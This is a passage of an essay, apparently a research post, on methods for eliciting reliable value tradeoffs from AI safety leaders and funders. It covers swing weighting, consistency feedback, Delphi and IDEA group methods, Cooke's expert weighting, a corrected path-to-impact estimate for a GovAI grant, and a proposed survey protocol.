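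## Which ways of asking give more reliable rates?

An adviser given a break-even rate only has to answer yes or no, but a funder comparing many kinds of project still needs the rates themselves. Decision analysts and psychologists have developed several methods for getting better numbers from people. Most tests of these methods check only whether the answers agree with one another, because checking whether they are right requires a known correct answer.

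### Swing weighting

People who say how important each good is tend to ignore how much of it is at stake. Swing weighting makes them compare improvements of a stated size, called swings. Suppose a funder wants rates between technical researchers, policy staff and donations to a general fund:

1. The funder states a range for each good: 0 to 10 extra researchers, 0 to 5 extra policy staff, and $0 to $2 million in extra donations.
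2. The adviser imagines all three goods at the bottom of their ranges and picks the one they would most like to move to the top. This adviser picks researchers, so that swing scores 100.
3. The adviser scores the other swings against it. Five policy staff score 80, meaning that they would do 80% as much good as the ten researchers, and the $2 million scores 50.
4. The funder divides each score by the size of the range.

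| Good | Range | Score | Value per unit | Worth in donations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 0 to 10 | 100 | 10 per person | $400,000 per person |
| Policy staff | 0 to 5 | 80 | 16 per person | $640,000 per person |
| Donations | $0 to $2 million | 50 | 25 per $1 million | |

The division assumes that the tenth researcher adds about as much as the first, so the ranges should be small compared with the whole field. The adviser also has to adjust the scores when the ranges change. If the donations ran up to $4 million, their score should rise to about 100. An adviser who still said 50 would unintentionally double the price of a researcher to $800,000.

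*Measuring value tradeoffs* (Baron, 2000) describes an experiment by Gregory Fischer that compared ways of asking. People judged job offers with salaries from $25,000 to $35,000 and either 10 to 20 or 5 to 25 days of vacation. Those who assigned importance weights directly gave vacation no more weight when its range doubled. Those who used swing weights came closer to doubling it, as did those who lowered the top salary until the two ranges mattered equally.

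Swing weighting doesn't remove every distortion. In one of Baron's own experiments, 53 people said how much money they would give up to save travel time, or the reverse, when buying a CD player for about $100 or a television for about $300. Their answers implied that an hour was worth 1.8 to 2 times as much when they were buying the television. They seem to have judged savings as a share of the price. The same effect appeared when they compared a difference in time with a difference in price, which is much like comparing two swings. A leader might put a higher price on a researcher if the question mentions a $100 million budget rather than a $1 million one.

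Letting people choose both amounts can make their rates more reliable. When Baron and Greene asked people to name both a tax increase and a cut in new land for national parks that would matter equally, the answers became more sensitive to quantity. A leader could similarly name a number of researchers and a sum of donations that they think would be equally good.

Jonas Moss notes that marketing studies often have people compare products on a scale that limits how strongly they can prefer one to another. Such a limit would have prevented the most extreme answers in Nuño Sempere's document experiment, but with a limit of ten times, someone who thought one document was 100 times as valuable as another could not have said so.

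*Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* tested swing weighting against three other methods in an experiment where 200 people weighted the criteria for choosing a nuclear waste site in the United States. Swing weights were fairly consistent and agreed reasonably well with weights from some of the other methods, but poorly with those from managers at the Department of Energy. Pricing out, in which people state what each improvement is worth in money, matched the managers' weights best, although its results differed most from those of the other methods. The managers' weights were also judgments, so matching them doesn't prove that a method is accurate. Still, the result is a reason to keep a direct dollar question in a leader survey and add swing weights.

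*Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) identifies 12 mistakes and suggests how to avoid them. Keeney had already called insensitivity to ranges "the most common critical mistake" in a 1992 book. Decision analysts also warn against confusing means with ends. A researcher is a means of reducing risk, so a leader asked to compare researchers with policy staff has to guess how much each would reduce it.

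Swing weighting also provides no way to check an expert's consistency across three goods, because it needs only two scores, which can never conflict. *Best-worst tradeoff method* calls the lack of a consistency check a serious shortcoming, and adds that analysts often skip such checks even with methods that allow them. The funder can add a check by asking one extra question.

### Showing people their contradictions

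In the example above, scores of 80 for the policy staff and 50 for the donations imply that $2 million does 62.5% as much good as five policy staff. Suppose the funder asks for that comparison directly and the adviser says 90%. Because the adviser rated the policy staff at 80% of the ten researchers, this answer implies that the $2 million does 80% × 90%, or 72%, as much good as the researchers, which is inconsistent with the adviser's earlier answer of 50%.

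Baron used a simple rule to suggest consistent answers:

correction factor = (direct ratio / product of the two steps)^(1/3)

The rule multiplies each of the two steps by a factor, here (0.50 / 0.72)^(1/3), or 0.886, and divides the direct ratio by it. The suggested answers are therefore 71%, 80% and 56%, and the implied price of a researcher falls from $400,000 to about $350,000. These answers are only suggestions because the rule, like a least-squares repair, spreads the correction evenly.

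Baron tried this with 58 people who compared health conditions such as blindness in one eye and total blindness. They first answered each question on a separate screen, then again with the three related questions together. On some screens they also saw suggested answers, which they were free to ignore. The table shows the typical factor by which the direct answer differed from the one implied by the other two.

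| Type of question | Separate screens | Three questions together | Together, with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time trade-off | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Direct rating | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

Most of the improvement occurred on screens that showed no suggestion. Seeing related questions side by side may be enough to make people notice when their answers conflict, and a survey can present questions that way at no cost. However, the screens with and without suggestions appeared in random order, so people may have applied what they learned on one kind to the other.

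Practice alone is unlikely to explain such gains. In Baron and colleagues' experiment with 60 students, those who saw their contradictions became more consistent on a new set of questions, while a control group without feedback did not.

None of this shows that the revised answers are better. Baron came closest to testing that, in an experiment where part of the right answer was known. Sixty-three people compared a mild side effect of cancer treatment with a more severe one, then compared half as much of the mild one (a 50% chance of it, or half the time) with the same severe one, so the second answer should have been half the first. It averaged 52.6% of the first, and 50.5% after a program made people adjust their answers until the ratios were consistent when multiplied. People also made larger changes when prompted to lower the second answer than when prompted to raise it, so the forced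 arithmetic alone doesn't explain the improvement. This is evidence of greater accuracy, but the original error was small, and halving a side effect is much simpler than comparing a researcher with a think tank.

An experiment with cars suggests the opposite. In *Are inconsistent decisions better?* (Linares, 2009), graduate students compared options in pairs and an algorithm removed the circular preferences. According to *Comparing inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices depending on entries*, most of the 18 students said that the new ranking did not represent their preferences any better. The two results are compatible because Linares's algorithm corrected the students' answers for them, whereas Baron's respondents could decide which of their own answers to change. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, whom Baron quotes, expect people to be surer of some answers than others, and the algorithm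 had no information about how sure the students were of each answer.

Feedback can also do harm if the analyst demands the wrong kind of consistency. In exercises for the Global Burden of Disease project, participants answered two differently worded questions about the same health conditions and had to revise their answers until they fit a formula. Critics later showed that logically consistent people could have good reasons to violate the formula. An analyst surveying leaders should therefore point out conflicts only between answers about the same goods in the same circumstances. If a leader would want $600,000 to lose a researcher but would pay only $200,000 to gain one, the analyst should ask why before treating the difference as a mistake.

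### Private estimates, discussion, private revision

Experts checking their own numbers can't discover facts that only a colleague knows. Group methods are meant to let experts share such facts without the most senior or confident person deciding the answer.

In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, and an organiser tells them the group's average or median, sometimes with the reasons people gave. They then answer again, repeating this until the answers stop changing much. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion. Hemming's *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* describes how experts study the problem and answer privately, see how their estimates compare, discuss them with a facilitator, then answer privately again. The organiser averages the final answers.

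Suppose three leaders privately value one more researcher at $200,000, $300,000 and $3 million. In the discussion, the third explains that their figure covers a 30-year career, while the others had been thinking about a three-year contract. The facilitator specifies three years and asks everyone to answer again in private, so that nobody has to back down in front of the others. The third leader may now say $500,000, and the remaining gap is a real disagreement.

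There is good evidence that these methods can improve factual estimates. In early Delphi experiments on questions with known answers, feedback made the groups' estimates more accurate. How much people changed their estimates depended on how far they were from the true answer as well as from the group's median, so they weren't simply following the majority. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports a more realistic trial, in which 76 people in eight groups predicted 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as changes in wildlife or physical conditions. The researchers scored the predictions afterwards and concluded that the protocol was practical and repeatable. *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* says more directly that the protocol improves accuracy.

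Groups can converge without becoming more accurate. In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) note that people in groups often discuss what everyone already knows and keep their own information to themselves. In their forecasting experiment, group size affected how often people changed their minds but not how much their forecasts improved. In *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright argue that even members of anonymous panels feel some pressure to agree, and that people may treat a colleague's confidence as a sign of status rather than knowledge.

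AI safety leaders often know one another and may depend on the same funders, so the pressure to agree could be strong. An organiser could reduce it by sharing the experts' reasons before their numbers. Others can check a reason such as "half of these trainees already had job offers in the field", whereas they would mainly learn from a median of $300,000 which answer is expected.

### Weighting experts by their record

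Roger Cooke's method, also called the classical model, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The organiser knows the answers to these questions but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a median and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. The organiser then calculates two scores:

- Calibration measures whether the truth falls inside the ranges as often as it should.
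- Information rewards narrow ranges, since an expert could always be safe by saying "between $1 and $1 trillion".

An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts with very poor calibration may get no weight at all.

With 20 test questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would find one answer below the range, nine between its lower end and the median, nine between the median and its upper end, and one above it. The calibration score is the probability that an expert with good calibration would miss this pattern by at least as much as the actual expert did:

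calibration = P(χ² ≥ 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ))

N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the share of answers that fell in each of the four parts, pᵢ is the expected share, and χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. An expert whose shares match the expected shares exactly scores 1. An overconfident expert with four answers below the range, six in each half and four above scores about 0.006. Even if narrower ranges give the overconfident expert twice the information score, the first expert gets more than 80 times as much weight.

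The method therefore penalizes overconfidence heavily, which might suit this field, since the ranges Sempere's participants gave often didn't overlap with their own later ones. But it works only if people who do well on the test questions also do well on the question that matters. The test questions can't cover the true value of a safety researcher, because nobody knows it.

Forecasts could partly replace questions with known answers. A funder could ask experts how many of this year's MATS fellows will work on AI safety in two years, how many qualified people will apply for an advertised job, or whether a research group will finish a project on time. The outcomes would be known soon enough to score the forecasts, and several of them affect how much a grant is worth.

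Before making a grant, a funder could also ask each adviser to predict the value that an independent panel will give the grant two years later. One reader of Sempere's grant experiment proposed that people instead forecast their own later estimate. This would show how much they expect to learn, and so how much it is worth paying for an evaluation.

Someone who predicts job placements well may not know whether the research is useful, and a good predictor of the panel's judgments may just share its opinions, including its mistakes. Asking some questions about outcomes that anyone can count would at least expose overconfidence.

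### Modelling the path to impact

Experts can forecast job placements and probabilities more naturally than they can say how many journalists are worth as much as one researcher. A funder could therefore ask them to forecast the steps by which a project might reduce risk, then calculate the project's value from those forecasts.

Sempere tried this for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), whose grant his participants had rated highly. In his report on the grant experiment, he considered a scenario in which artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) arrives before 2030, DeepMind builds it in Britain, and GovAI's influence there makes a good outcome more likely. He first gave each step a single number and estimated that GovAI reduced existential risk by 8.1 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). When he replaced the numbers with ranges, his estimate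 rose to 52 basis points.

Neither figure follows from his inputs:

| Step | Single value | 90% range | Average of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI arrives before 2030 | 12% | 1% to 30% | 9% |
| It arrives in Britain, if so | 30% | 10% to 50% | 25% |
| DeepMind builds it, if so | 90% | 80% to 100% | 89% |
| GovAI raises the chance of a good outcome | 5 points | 0.1 to 10 points | 2.6 points |
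| Product of the four steps | 16 basis points | | 5 basis points |

The published 8.1 should be about 16. Sempere apparently also multiplied by the 50% chance that things would go well without GovAI. The published 52 should be about 5.2, which looks like a misplaced decimal point. With both corrected, the estimate fell by about two-thirds instead of rising more than sixfold.

The estimate fell because the new ranges had lower averages than the single values they replaced. When the steps are independent, the average of their product equals the product of their averages, so switching to ranges with the same averages would have left the result at 16. The largest change was to GovAI's effect, about which Sempere wrote that he had changed his mind.

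The ranges show how uncertain the result is. The median is about 1 basis point, and the 90% range runs from less than 0.1 to about 20. Uncertainty about GovAI's effect on the chance of a good outcome accounts for about 60% of the spread on a logarithmic scale, so that is the step to investigate. Sempere based his estimate of 5 points mostly on Allan Dafoe of GovAI having taken a senior strategy job at DeepMind, and called this method very crude.

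His conclusion that GovAI was an outstanding opportunity still holds after the correction. At $100 million per basis point, the $429,770 grant only had to produce 0.0043 basis points, about 1/1,200 of the corrected estimate for GovAI.

The mistakes are also the best argument for the method, because anyone can find them. Sempere published every step, whereas an expert who only said "52 basis points" would have left nothing to check. Readers could also see what the model left out. One objected that the four steps omit bringing people into the field, which they saw as GovAI's main benefit, but also found the estimate too optimistic.

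Breaking a judgment into parts makes it more accurate only if people know the parts well enough. Suppose an expert's direct guess is typically off by a factor of ten. An estimate built from four independent, equally uncertain parts will be more accurate only if the expert is typically off by less than a factor of 3.2 on each part. That seems achievable for the share of trainees who stay in the field, but not for one organisation's effect on humanity's survival.

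Some experimental evidence supports judging parts separately. In one experiment, groups evaluated credit card applicants, and researchers compared their judgments with a bank's model built from a large amount of data. Groups that judged the parts separately came closer to the model. Simple ways of setting the weights also worked better than asking for complicated ratios. But credit card applicants resemble one another far more than AI safety projects do, and the bank had seen what happened to earlier applicants.

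For smaller decisions, Sempere prefers relative comparisons. He estimated that his comparison exercise took 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant, counting everyone's time. At that rate, evaluating the 300 to 1,000 grants he thought the effective altruism community made each year would take 0.5 to 2 full-time staff.

### Language models as interviewers and estimators

A language model could reduce the effort that the slower methods require by interviewing each leader. It could explain what a swing is, query an answer that looks reversed, and point out when three ratios conflict, while the leader still remembers the reasons for them. The main risk is that the model mentions a figure as an example, which could anchor the leader's answers. The organiser could prevent this by allowing the model to mention only numbers that appear in the survey or that the leader has already given.

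A funder could also ask an AI model for the rates themselves, which would make many of the tests in the earlier sections easy to run. The funder could ask it the same question in hundreds of separate conversations, changing only the number of researchers, the order of the options or an irrelevant sum mentioned at the start. If the model's price for a researcher doubled whenever the prompt mentioned $1 million instead of $300,000, the funder would know not to use that price.

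A model could pass these tests and still make the same error in all its answers. If its training data included the leader surveys, its agreement with leaders would not independently confirm those answers. A fairer comparison would have models and human advisers forecast the same job placements and later evaluations, and score both the same way.

### A protocol for a leader survey

The following steps combine the methods with the best evidence behind them:

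| Step | Fault it addresses |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the researcher's ability, the length of the work, what happens otherwise, and where the money comes from. | Leaders answer different questions, as they seem to have done in 2018. |
| 2. Give leaders the facts, but no earlier results or opinions, and collect private answers. | Published figures and colleagues' views act as anchors. |
| 3. Ask for swing weights with stated ranges, and show related questions together. | Importance weights ignore how much is at stake. |
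| 4. Ask a random half about 1 researcher and the other half about 100, with the cost per researcher on screen. | Values barely change with quantity. |
| 5. Add one direct dollar question and one comparison that closes a loop. | Contradictions and reversed answers stay hidden. |
| 6. Show each leader any conflict, let them revise, and keep both sets of answers. | One person's rates don't multiply through. |
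| 7. Share the reasons anonymously, discuss the facts, and collect private answers again. | Leaders lack information that others have, or defer to them. |
| 8. Ask for the steps behind the rate, and for forecasts that will resolve within two years. | Errors that everyone shares don't show up as disagreement. |
| 9. Repeat the main questions after six months. | Nobody knows how stable the answers are. |

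The dollar question in step 5 could take the form of 80,000 Hours' genie question, because both options in the genie question are gains. The cost per researcher in step 4 is one of the aids that made US officials more sensitive to a programme's impact in Toma and Bell's experiment.

The full protocol would probably take each leader two to three hours, about as long as Sempere's grant experiment. If an organiser has only 30 minutes, as at the 2024 forum, they should keep the first three steps and the extra comparison in step 5, and ask about three goods instead of ten. The discussion and forecasts are worth the extra hours when a large grant depends on the answer.
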